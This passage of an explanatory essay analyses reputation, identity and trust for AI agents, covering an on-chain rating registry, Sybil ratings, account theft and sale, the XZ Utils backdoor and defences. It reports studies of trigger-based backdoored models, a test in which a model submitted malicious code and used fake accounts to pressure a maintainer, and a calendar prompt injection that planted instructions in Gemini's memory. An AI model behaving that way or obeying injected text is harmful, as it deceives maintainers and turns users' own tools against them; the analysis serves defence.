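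The forecast gets much worse if the operator may have changed the model without telling anyone. After 400 good results, the beta formula estimates a success rate of 401/402, or about 99.75%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the operator has since changed the model, and that the new model would get only 90% of invoices right. The expected success rate falls to 0.7 × 99.75% + 0.3 × 90%, or about 96.8%. The expected error rate is about thirteen times as high, although nobody has seen the agent make an error.

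Hu and colleagues have a second objection to prediction, which applies even when an agent's configuration is fixed. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and the hidden behaviour survived further training meant to remove it. A record built without the trigger would show none of that behaviour. They conclude that an agent's score is systematically misleading, whereas a person's is merely noisy.

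That conclusion is too strong for agents in general. It fits an agent built to deceive, but human swindlers also behave well until the big sale, and people still find ratings useful. For an honest operator's agent, the more common risk is that next month's invoices differ from last month's. Hu and colleagues also say that relying on an agent's statistical regularities is degraded, which is weaker than their headline claim that reputation is structurally inapplicable.

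### Making the operator pay

An agent may be indifferent to its score, but its operator earns money from the agent. If a bad record loses the operator business, the operator has a reason to test the agent, supervise it and switch it off when it misbehaves. Sellers on eBay have a similar reason to supervise their packing staff.

This incentive weakens as the record improves, because a good record also gives the operator more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* models both effects. A better and longer record brings the agent more money to handle, which raises both future fees and the amount the operator could steal today.

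Suppose an operator earns a 2% fee on the money its agent handles, could keep 60% of that money by cheating, and would have to spend $500 to re-establish itself under a new name. If the agent handles $800 a month, cheating brings in $480 but costs the operator the $16 fee and the $500 restart, for a loss of $36. If it handles $10,000 a month, the operator gains $6,000 − $200 − $500 = $5,300. Cheating brings an immediate profit once the agent handles more than about $862 a month. Above that amount, the operator stays honest only if its old name will earn enough more than a new one to offset that profit.

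The model's remedy is a deposit, or stake, that the operator forfeits after misconduct. In the example, at $10,000 a month, a deposit of 53% of the money handled removes the extra immediate profit from misconduct, because $6,000 − $5,300 − $500 leaves $200, the same as the honest fee. This calculation leaves out what honest work costs the operator, so the deposit should be somewhat larger. Deposits also tie up honest operators' money, and *Tempting the Agent* warns that a heavy one can lead them to put less effort into quality.

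An operator can also keep the name and misbehave just rarely enough that the score doesn't fall. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) works out how many bad entries an agent can offset with good ones. Suppose each bad entry cancels four good ones. The agent can then have 200 bad entries in every 1,000 indefinitely without lowering its score. If the penalty grows, so that the first bad entry cancels four good ones, the second eight, the third twelve and so on, it can have only 21 bad entries in 1,000.

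Escalating penalties therefore help a lot against an agent that sticks to one pattern. Agents that adapt to their current score or coordinate with others may still beat a rule that passes this test. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* compared several rules and found that none performed best throughout.

### When there is no operator to punish

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's commercial services, where the operator is usually a known company, but they expect it to fail in two later stages.

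In the first, agents pass work to other agents. The invoice agent hires a second to read scanned pages, which hires a third to translate them, and the third gets an account number wrong. The human at the top of the chain takes the blame for something she barely understood and couldn't control, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Reid and colleagues similarly argue that when agents interact across organisational boundaries, they can produce failures that no single organisation's controls cover.

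The objection is weaker than it looks for commercial work. When a builder's subcontractor makes a mistake, the householder complains to the builder, who can pursue the subcontractor. Similarly, an operator responsible for a whole chain of agents can't prevent every error, but can choose which agents to hire and refuse any that nobody is accountable for. The harder question is whether anyone can work out afterwards which agent made the mistake.

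In the second stage, no person is responsible for the agent. Their examples include agents launched by other agents or by online collectives, abandoned agents that nobody switched off, and agents on blockchains that control their own wallets and pay their own running costs. No operator would be harmed if such an agent lost its good reputation.

Hu and colleagues say the world is heading towards these stages but don't measure how quickly. Buyers also have some influence, since a company can refuse to give its bank details to an agent without a named operator. Buyers that are AI agents may be less careful, though, and an agent buying a one-cent service is unlikely to ask who owns the seller.

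### A company run by software

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal answer to both problems. It begins with a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

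They argue that the law needs two kinds of identity to deal with this. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that misbehaved.

They explain the second with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment never deters Betty. If each twin is equally happy when either gets her way, the law has to punish both to deter them. Whether two copies of an agent are more like the first pair or the second depends on their goals, which outsiders can't easily see.

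Thick identity matters, they say, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does. When a shop employee commits a crime for his own reasons, the law punishes him and also considers whether the shop was careless. They think the law should be able to do the same with AI agents.

They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. One A-corp could cover a single agent or a swarm, including models from several companies.

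Control would depend on cryptographic keys. The managing AI would hold a master key and issue limited permissions to the others. One might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with the A-corp would check the signature on a message and wouldn't need to know which copy sent it. The law would treat every action signed with a valid permission as the A-corp's own, so it couldn't escape liability by blaming a subordinate agent. The signatures would also leave a trail for investigators.

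Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone having to sort the agents. An AI system needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and in this scheme the A-corp holds both. AI managers would therefore share control only with systems that have the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

The proposal conflicts here with Hu and colleagues, who count an agent's inability to suffer as a reason sanctions can't work. Arbel and colleagues' proposal only requires an agent to adjust its plans when a fine would leave it with fewer resources. An agent that reads its budget before acting could do that even if it remembered nothing about the offence, because its smaller bank balance would reflect the fine. But Arbel and colleagues are predicting how A-corps would organise themselves, and their prediction depends on agents that plan competently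 over long periods.

The arrangement would do more for thin identity. An owner who closed an A-corp with a bad record and opened another would still appear in the register as the owner of both, so starting again would no longer hide that record. But an operator could get around this by paying someone else to sign the forms as owner.

Owners would also have limited liability by default, which Arbel and colleagues favour partly because it would encourage people to use the scheme. If an A-corp with $5,000 in the bank sends a $50,000 payment to a thief, the customer may recover only a tenth of the loss. Courts could hold an owner liable for underfunding the A-corp, but the customer would have to sue. A careful customer would want to see the A-corp's balance before handing over the invoices.

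An A-corp's record would resemble a company's. Its managers could change models every night and it would legally remain the same A-corp, just as a firm survives the replacement of all its staff. This legal continuity gives customers someone to sue, but it doesn't show whether the new model reads invoices as well as the old one. Hu and colleagues similarly describe the scheme as a useful complement that restructures liability but leaves the agent itself without a reputation.

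### Tying the record to the configuration

Hu and colleagues prefer to constrain agents beforehand and watch them while they work, so that nobody has to rely on a reputation. Their remedy has three parts. The first cryptographically binds an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. The second compares the agent's actions, as they happen, with a declared specification and checks for sudden changes in behaviour. The third restricts or shuts down an agent that departs from the specification.

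The first part somewhat undercuts their larger claim, because resetting a score when the configuration changes makes sense only if the score was meaningful while the configuration stayed the same. Read that way, they are mainly arguing against attaching ratings to names.

They also acknowledge that binding has a practical problem of granularity. If memory counts as part of the configuration, an agent that writes itself a note after each invoice becomes a new agent every time and never collects a second rating. If memory doesn't count, a poisoned note can change the agent's behaviour while its record stays intact. An intermediate approach is to reset the score only when the model, instructions or tools change, keeping some of the old evidence. If an update kept a tenth of the weight of 400 good ratings, the beta formula would give the new version 41/42, or about 0.976. One bad result would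 then lower the score to 0.953, compared with 0.995 if all 400 still counted.

Monitoring is easier for an agent's operator than for its customers. The invoice company can't install a monitor inside a stranger's agent, but it can watch its own side of the transaction. For example, it could limit payments to accounts on its supplier list, hold any payment over $2,000 for a day and cap the weekly total. These controls work whatever model the agent runs. They would also catch an attacker who had hijacked a good agent, if the money was going to an account not on the list.

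Hu and colleagues also fear that scores can do harm. Users may trust a highly rated agent with more important work than they should, and regulators may feel less need to act when a rating system already exists. Blame can also shift from the operator, who could be regulated, to a score that nobody is responsible for.

### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004, the public standard whose ratings Xiong and colleagues studied, runs on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two cheaper blockchains, BSC and Base, a few days later.

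The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number, which its owner can transfer to someone else, and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is meant to store independent checks, such as hardware attestations or cryptographic proofs of the agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the validation registry on any of the three blockchains in data ending on 13 May 2026.

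They collected every registration and rating up to that date. The registries held 173,473 agents, most of which didn't appear to do anything. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description. On BSC, nearly all had one, but many of the descriptions were copies. The same sentence advertising a trading agent described 49,187 agents across the three blockchains, almost all on BSC.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
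|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
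| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Almost anyone can rate an agent, whether or not they have used it. The registry refuses ratings only from the agent's owner and authorised operators, and an owner can get round this by opening another account. An earlier draft that Ethereum published required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance and limited scores to between 0 and 100, though it warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The authorisation rule would also have let an agent withhold permission from a customer it had cheated.

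#### What a good score costs

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants to lift the average to a target *t* by adding *k* ratings of 100. The new average is (*n* × *m* + *k* × 100) / (*n* + *k*). Setting this to at least *t* and solving for *k* gives the formula that Xiong and colleagues use:

k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

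An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 perfect ratings to reach 90. If the invoice agent's four hundred ratings averaged 80, it would need 400 × 10 / 10 = 400 perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost $1.08 on Base. Reaching 95 would take 400 × 15 / 5 = 1,200 perfect ratings and cost $3.24.

Few real agents have close to four hundred ratings. The average rated agent has 2.0 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. Among ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale, one perfect rating was enough to bring the median agent's score to 90 on each blockchain, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

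The formula assumes that no rating can exceed 100, but the live registry accepts numbers up to 1 followed by 38 zeros, positive or negative. One rating of 4,090 would lift the invoice agent from 80 to 90. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

For now there isn't much to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, as Xiong and colleagues point out, but it would hardly be worth a thief's time. The low price of fake ratings will matter more if agents with these scores start to handle larger sums.

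#### Who wrote the ratings

A new blockchain account usually can't do anything until someone sends it money for transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first funded each reviewer and flagged groups of reviewers as Sybils when their funding came from the same source, directly or through a chain of accounts.

This rule could flag innocent people. Many people buy their first digital currency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. The researchers ignored money that came from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they describe no exception for exchanges. An employer who sets up accounts for ten staff, or someone who sends a friend a few dollars to get started, would also create a link. Applying the rule to ordinary Base accounts that have never rated an agent would be a good check. If it linked most of those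 as well, the 90.6% would mean very little.

The rule can also miss fakes. In one case on Base, a single operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards. The researchers found the group by tracing the money past the contract to the account that operated it, which the main rule doesn't do.

How much these errors matter depends on the blockchain. On BSC, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total, and 73% of those ratings were a score of 70. Even if every other flagged reviewer there were innocent, most of the ratings would still come from this group. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote only 41% of the ratings, and most agents still had at least one rating after the researchers removed those ratings. Base is the least certain case because its figures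 depend on more than 2,700 flagged reviewers, some of whom could be exchange customers.

Two other findings don't depend on the flags. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that agents there use, so at least 93.8% had not used it to pay the agents they rated. If the ratings measured quality, agents that did well on one blockchain should also tend to do well on another, but among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the correlation was only 0.05. Nearly all of these agents scored above 90 on BSC, which leaves little room for a correlation to show, but such similar scores wouldn't help a buyer choose either.

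The fake ratings didn't always raise scores. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median Ethereum score by 11 points but raised the median BSC score by about 9. The BSC result looks more like accounts producing activity in bulk than operators promoting their own agents.

#### Which faults a better design could fix

Several of the problems come from ERC-8004 itself. It has no common scale for ratings, so reviewers on Base entered 730 revenue figures in the same field that others used for scores out of 100. It averages all the entries regardless of what they measure, doesn't limit how often one reviewer can rate the same agent (the most so far is 1,181 times) and doesn't check claims of payment. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without that claim.

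Xiong and colleagues propose six repairs:

- a standard test that separates working agents from reserved names, so that directories can hide the latter
- a fixed unit and range for each type of rating
- a median or trimmed average, with a cap on each reviewer's influence
- a verifiable payment or task behind every rating
- a cost for influencing a score that rises with the money at stake, such as a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute
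- a default Sybil filter that limits the influence of each group of accounts with a common funder

The fixed range would stop an attacker from distorting the score with one enormous number, and using the median would make small changes to the score harder. If all 400 of the invoice agent's ratings were 89, 40 perfect ratings would raise the average to 90, but raising the median to 90 would take about 400. If the existing ratings were all 80, the median would give almost no extra protection, because raising either the average or the median to 90 would take about 400 perfect ratings. On Base, 400 ratings cost about a dollar, so the fixes that raise the price of ratings matter most.

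Requiring payment adds little to the cost of faking a track record, since an operator can buy from its own agent and lose little more than the transaction fee. The default Sybil filter could also treat thousands of honest customers as one person if they funded their wallets from the same exchange.

Any public rating of agents would have other problems, however well designed. Reviewers are easy to create, and an agent's scores on easy jobs don't show how it will handle hard ones. Even in human marketplaces with verified customers, most ratings end up nearly the same. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that about 95% of listings on one large platform have close to the top score.

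None of the six repairs deals with a change of configuration. An ERC-8004 identifier belongs to whoever controls a blockchain account, so an operator with 400 genuine ratings could replace the agent's model and keep them all. The validation registry could help if agents used it to publish a signed code for their current model and instructions, and if each rating recorded the code in force at the time. A buyer could then count only the ratings for the current version, which for many agents would be very few.

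## What happens when a trusted identity is stolen, sold or turned?

A well-rated agent keeps its ratings when its operator swaps the underlying model, a thief steals the key to its account, or a stranger buys the account. Whoever controls an identifier can use the trust attached to it. A long record brings bigger orders, quicker approvals and access to other people's systems, so it is worth more to a thief than a short one.

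The new holder also has less reason to deal honestly. A seller who expects $380 from future deals would lose by cheating a customer out of $100. A thief who expects the owner to recover the account by the weekend gets nothing from deals after that.

### What an old check and a long record are worth

Suppose that 1% of a site's accounts come under someone else's control each month, and that the site checks people's identities only once, when they join. After n months, the chance that the person who passed the check still controls the account is 0.99ⁿ, which is 89% after a year and 79% after two.

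The 1% is only an illustration, and at 0.1% a month the figure after two years would be 98%. But the rate probably varies by account. Thieves and buyers prefer accounts with good records, so the old check is probably least reliable for the accounts people trust most.

Customers who watch the ratings may notice a takeover, but they will take longer if the account has a long record. Under the beta formula, an account with 20 good dealings and no bad ones scores about 0.95. If customers avoid accounts that score below 0.9, a thief can cheat two of them before the rest stay away, because the score is 0.91 after one bad dealing and 0.875 after two. An account with 200 good dealings falls below 0.9 only after 22 bad ones. At $500 a customer, a thief could take $1,000 with the short record and $11,000 with the long one.

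A forgetting factor closes most of this gap:

| Weight kept by old ratings at each new one | Bad dealings that bring 20 good ones below 0.9 | Bad dealings that bring 200 good ones below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 22 |
| 98% | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

This also hurts honest sellers. With a factor of 90%, a seller with a long clean record drops to 0.83 after one lost parcel and needs 16 good dealings in a row to get back above 0.9. If buyers avoid anyone below that line, she may never get those 16 dealings. A factor of 98% is a reasonable compromise for a busy seller. She can survive a few accidents, and a thief can cheat five buyers instead of 22.

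### Theft: the npm packages of September 2025

JavaScript programmers download ready-made code, called packages, from a public registry named npm. Josh Junon maintained several widely used packages, including chalk and debug. In September 2025 he received an email that seemed to come from npm's support staff. According to Security Boulevard's *How npm Security Collapsed Thanks To a 2FA Exploit* (2025), the attackers had registered the web address they used, npmjs.help, on 4 September. Their emails told maintainers to update their two-factor authentication by 10 September or lose access to their accounts.

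The link led to an imitation of npm's site, where Junon is thought to have typed his username, password and one-time code. The fake site probably relayed them to the real one, according to The Hacker News (2025). In such an attack, the relay takes seconds, so the code still works and the attacker is logged in as the victim.

At around 13:00 UTC on 8 September, the attackers began publishing altered versions of Junon's packages. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 18 affected packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code tried to steal cryptocurrency. Before the user saw or approved a payment, the code replaced its destination with a similar-looking one that the attackers controlled.

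fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* recounts that an outsider noticed about an hour later and told Junon. "Sorry everyone, I should have paid more attention," Junon wrote. The security firm Upwind estimates that clean versions replaced the bad ones after roughly two hours. People usually download these packages about 24 million times in two hours, though many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions.

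Programmers had trusted the packages' names and the account that published them, and Junon had earned that trust. The one-time code also worked as designed, since it was correct when entered, but npm could not tell whether the person entering it was the person who had received it.

### Sale: accounts with a past

People bought and sold MTurk worker IDs on Facebook. Researchers relied on a worker's approval rating and registered country, and both stayed the same when somebody else logged in, because the marketplace identified workers by their login.

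Honest members regularly leave sites, which gives buyers a source of aged accounts. A departing member has no further use for a good record, so almost any price is a gain. Lending out a personhood credential is appealing for the same reason. For AI agents, the ERC-8004 registry allows such sales, since an owner can transfer an agent's number to another person with its ratings attached.

The economist Steven Tadelis analysed the trade in business names in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, a firm's only asset is its name, and customers can see the name's track record but not when it changes owners. Owners who leave the business can therefore sell good names to newcomers.

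Tadelis shows that competent newcomers won't always outbid incompetent ones for a good name, even though a competent owner can keep it good. If customers believed that only competent people bought good names, they would blame a bad result on bad luck and go on trusting the name. An incompetent owner could then profit from the name as much as a competent one, and would buy it too.

The problem is worse when the buyer intends to steal. If newcomers earn $30 less per sale than established traders for their first ten sales, an honest newcomer would pay up to $300 to buy an established name and skip this stage. A swindler who plans to collect one $2,000 prepayment and disappear could pay several times as much and still profit.

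### Patience: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression programs that many Linux systems depend on. One man, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how he came to share control with an attacker.

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch in October 2021 and more over the following months. From April 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow. Kumar first complained that Collin hadn't accepted one of Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four others. In June, Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens sympathised and suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else.

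By the end of that June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By 30 December 2022, Tan could change the project's code directly. Tan published a first official release the following March and added the backdoor, inside files that looked like test data, in February 2024, 28 months after the first patch. The packaged release also contained a script, absent from the public source code, that installed the backdoor on certain Linux systems. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in.

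Andres Freund, a developer who isn't a security researcher, reported it on 28 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* notes that the infected version never spread widely and did no damage. It also notes that the attacker became a maintainer, whereas most such attacks slip bad code past one.

As far as anyone knows, the identity "Jia Tan" never changed hands, but the XZ project did. Linux distributions had relied on XZ for years because of Collin's work, and Tan inherited their trust along with the power to publish. So Tan both built an honest-looking record and took over an older one, which Collin had built and gave up voluntarily.

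The complaining accounts had no track record. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked databases, and Cox thinks the accounts were probably fake. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described a July cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In both cases, accounts with no history pressed a maintainer to trust another contributor's work. But Kumar and Ens were backing a contributor who had already done months of useful work, while the model's activity lasted at most four days.

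Tan's method took a lot of human labour, which may be why it is rare. Labour is less of a limit for software agents. One operator could run agents like Kai Gritun in dozens of projects for years and wait for some to gain control of something valuable.

### An agent turned in place

An attacker can take control of an AI agent without stealing or buying its account. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

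Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* describes an attack that researchers at Tel Aviv University demonstrated on Google's assistant Gemini. The attacker sends the victim a calendar event with instructions hidden in its description. When the victim asks Gemini to summarise the day's schedule, it reads the event, and the instructions enter its memory. Days later, the victim says "thank you" in an unrelated conversation, and Gemini carries out the instructions, such as switching on devices in the victim's home.

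The user had trusted an assistant that had a good history and permission to control the house. Every identity check would still have passed, because the user, the company and the model had not changed. The assistant failed to separate its user's requests from a stranger's text, and its memory then carried that text into later conversations.

A less obvious attack on the invoice agent could use a forged email to make it note in its memory that one supplier has changed banks. Like a doctored clone, the agent would probably pass the company's test on sample invoices, and its good record would still be a reliable guide to every job except the next payment to that supplier.

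### What the defences do, and what they cost

#### Checking again when something changes

A site can ask for fresh proof of identity when an account shows signs of a new holder, such as an unfamiliar device, a change of ownership or, for an agent, a new model or new instructions. These signs are weak because honest people also change devices. Suppose thieves take over 10 of 1,000 accounts in a month, always from a new device, and 5% of the other 990 holders also switch devices. The site challenges about 60 people, and about 50 of them are honest. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of honest people, it locks out about one of them each month.

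Checks at every change or every month keep old verifications from going stale, but only for takeovers that the checks can detect. Suppose takeovers happen at the earlier rate of 1% a month, and half of them are sales in which the seller helps the buyer pass the check. Even if the checks caught every theft, the chance that an account was still in the same hands after 24 months would be about 89%, compared with 79% without them.

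The form of the check matters as much as its timing. A passkey or hardware security key signs a login only for the web address where its owner registered it, so if Junon had used one, the thief's site at npmjs.help would have received nothing useful. But people lose keys, and thieves can target the procedure for replacing them instead.

Frequent re-checks can also make phishing easier, because each message asking people to renew their security settings makes them more used to obeying such messages. The phishers who targeted Junon pretended to be running such a check. A site should therefore ask for renewal only after members have gone to the site and logged in themselves, never through a link in an email.

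#### Resetting the record on transfer

If a record belongs to whoever earned it, a site could reset the score to a newcomer's level whenever an account changes owners. The buyer would then gain nothing by paying for an old account. This is easy to enforce for declared transfers of agents on a blockchain, because the registry can record each change of owner.

But the owner can hide the sale by giving the buyer her password, or the secret key that controls the agent, and keeping the account in her own name. Resetting the track record after a sale then punishes only the people who report their sales honestly. A reset also destroys value in ordinary sales. A family shop's customer may care more about the staff, suppliers and recipes, which survive the sale, than about who owns the shop.

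Tadelis gives another reason for hesitation in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002). A trader who is about to retire normally has little reason to stay honest, but if she can sell her name, she has a reason to keep it clean, because a bad final month would lower the price. In his model, letting customers see that a name has changed hands can even leave society worse off. That result concerns owners who put in more or less effort, though, and doesn't extend to buyers who mean to steal. A sensible middle course would be to mark the date of the sale and show the ratings from before and after it separately.

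#### Announcing changes in advance

An attacker who changes something often profits before anyone notices. A compulsory delay before changes take effect gives other people time to look. *ERC-8172*, Cyberpaisa's proposed optional addition to the ERC-8004 registry, would delay changes to the link to an agent's description. Without the delay, an owner can pass verification and then instantly change where the agent runs or how it is set up.

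According to *The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026), an owner can keep an agent's ratings while changing the model behind it, for example by switching to a cheaper model three weeks after a client has vetted the agent.

Under ERC-8172 the owner would first have to queue the new link. The blockchain then publishes the old link, the new one and the block at which the change can take effect. The owner can cancel the change before that block, and afterwards anyone can activate it. A delay of 300 blocks, about an hour on Ethereum, gives clients time to pause their jobs or test the agent again. The contract that approves finished work could also reject a job if the agent's description changed partway through.

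Antoine, who writes for a company that sells blockchain monitoring, acknowledges that the proposal sets no minimum delay, covers only that one link and helps only if somebody is watching. In March 2026 it was still waiting for a final reviewer. A further gap, which seems more serious, is that an owner can change the model that answers at the address in the description without changing the link. This changes nothing on the blockchain, so no delay begins. The delay would work much better if the description included a signed code for the model and instructions, and clients checked each reply against it.

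Antoine also assumes that an agent's owner can't manipulate its reputation score, which is hard to reconcile with Xiong and colleagues' finding that a rating costs a few cents at most.

Delays also hold up honest owners, who must wait to announce a repaired version through the same link after discovering a security hole. Software packages involve the same trade-off. A programmer who waited one day before installing any new npm release would have avoided the September attack entirely, but would also have run known flaws for an extra day whenever a release fixed one. If everybody waited, fewer people would be running the new version and noticing problems, so waiting depends on specialists who inspect releases without using them.

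#### Credentials that last for one task

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. Unmitigated Risk proposes giving an AI agent a new credential for each task, with only the permissions that task needs, and letting it expire when the task ends. In one example, the credential lets an agent read a calendar and sign documents for 30 minutes. A service called an orchestrator holds the user's real logins and attaches them to approved requests, so the agent never has them. A verifier also checks an attestation of the agent's software and machine before issuing a credential.

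Short-lived task credentials sharply limit ordinary theft. Someone who copies a yearly key on the day it is issued can use it for a year, while a copied task credential is useless after half an hour. If the credential is tied to the agent's own machine, the copy is useless from the start.

The burden falls on whoever runs the verifier. A company with 1,000 agents that each do 20 tasks a day would need 20,000 credentials a day instead of 1,000 a year, and no agent could start work while the service was down. Mark Novak, commenting on the proposal, suggests the service would probably need to be available 99.9999% of the time, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

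The proposal is less convincing against the calendar attack, its main example. Fresh credentials don't clear an agent's memory. When the victim says "thank you" days later, the assistant could receive a new, valid credential for that conversation and still follow the planted instructions. The operator would also have to wipe the memory between tasks, or at least keep text from strangers out of it. But an invoice agent whose memory was wiped after each task would have to keep relearning which suppliers send their bills in an unusual format.

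Expiry also doesn't prevent misuse during a task. If the job is to pay an invoice and the invoice contains injected text, the agent already has permission to send money.

### A score beside a verified identity

Some designs use both a one-shot check and a track record but don't merge them into one number. Hood's *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026) proposes this for the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a suggested standard for traffic between agents. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and has no official standing. Its fourth version appeared on 30 October 2026.

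Each agent's tier shows how well its identity has been verified. An operator can qualify an agent for the top tier by, for example, proving that it controls a web domain or entering the agent in a public log. An agent in the middle tier only claims to belong to an organisation, and the bottom tier is for experiments. In the previous version, which has the same tiers, Hood generally restricts middle-tier agents to reading documents and answering queries.

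Separately, an issuer signs a score between 0 and 1 for the agent's conduct. A new agent starts between 0.4 and 0.6. Hood insists that readers keep this score apart from identity verification. An agent with a verified identity and a bad history could score 0.3, while an unverified one that has behaved well could score 0.85. A buyer could not see this difference in a single combined score.

The score must include the time the issuer computed it, or it counts as absent. Hood recommends that a buyer accept a score up to 24 hours old for a harmless query, five minutes old for a change to outside data and 30 seconds old for a purchase. The draft also advises issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. A score refreshed every five minutes would be recent enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time. The issuer would have to recompute it every 30 seconds,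 or 2,880 times a day, for the agent to be able to buy at any moment.

A recently computed score can still rest on old evidence. An issuer using the plain beta formula would give an account with 200 good dealings and five recent thefts a score of 0.97, even if it computed the score ten seconds ago. The draft leaves the formula to each issuer and advises giving older agents with clean histories higher scores, which makes those agents more attractive to steal. A recent score protects buyers only if the issuer hears about bad conduct quickly and gives it enough weight.

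The draft also doesn't yet specify what should happen to an agent's tier when its operator loses control of the domain that earned it, as happens when an identity is stolen or sold. A criminal who breaks into the issuer can sign any score, and Hood says the protocol can't prevent this, though buyers could compare scores from several issuers.

### Which defence would have stopped which attack

| Case | Would probably have stopped it or limited the harm | Would have done little |
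|---|---|---|
| npm | A login key tied to the real site; a day's wait before installing new releases | Extra weight on recent conduct, because the harm came before any bad reports |
| Traded MTurk accounts | Live identity checks at unpredictable times, if the seller had stopped cooperating | A reset on declared transfers, because nobody declared them |
| XZ Utils | Independent review of each release | Re-authentication, resets and short-lived credentials |
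| Gemini and the calendar | Keeping strangers' text out of memory; asking the user before each physical action | New logins, new credentials and any check of the model's identity |

Delays would have helped much less against XZ than against npm. Outsiders caught the npm releases within about an hour, but no one reported the XZ backdoor until 33 days after its first release, so even a 30-day wait would have ended too soon.

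Re-authentication would not have helped, because Tan could have proved every morning that Collin was dealing with the same Jia Tan as the day before. A passport check might have put off someone who wanted to stay anonymous, but a determined group could have recruited a person with a real passport. Giving more weight to recent conduct wouldn't have helped either, since Tan did nothing visibly wrong before the backdoor.

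The remaining safeguard is to check the work, no matter who did it. Someone could have compared the packaged release with the public source code and found the additional script. But packaging normally adds other files of the same kind, so a reviewer would also have had to read this one closely. A company that hires an invoice agent can apply the same principle with less effort by holding any payment to a new bank account until an employee has phoned the supplier.

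For software, this rule usually means that two maintainers must approve every release. Collin had maintained XZ almost alone until Jia Tan became its second maintainer.
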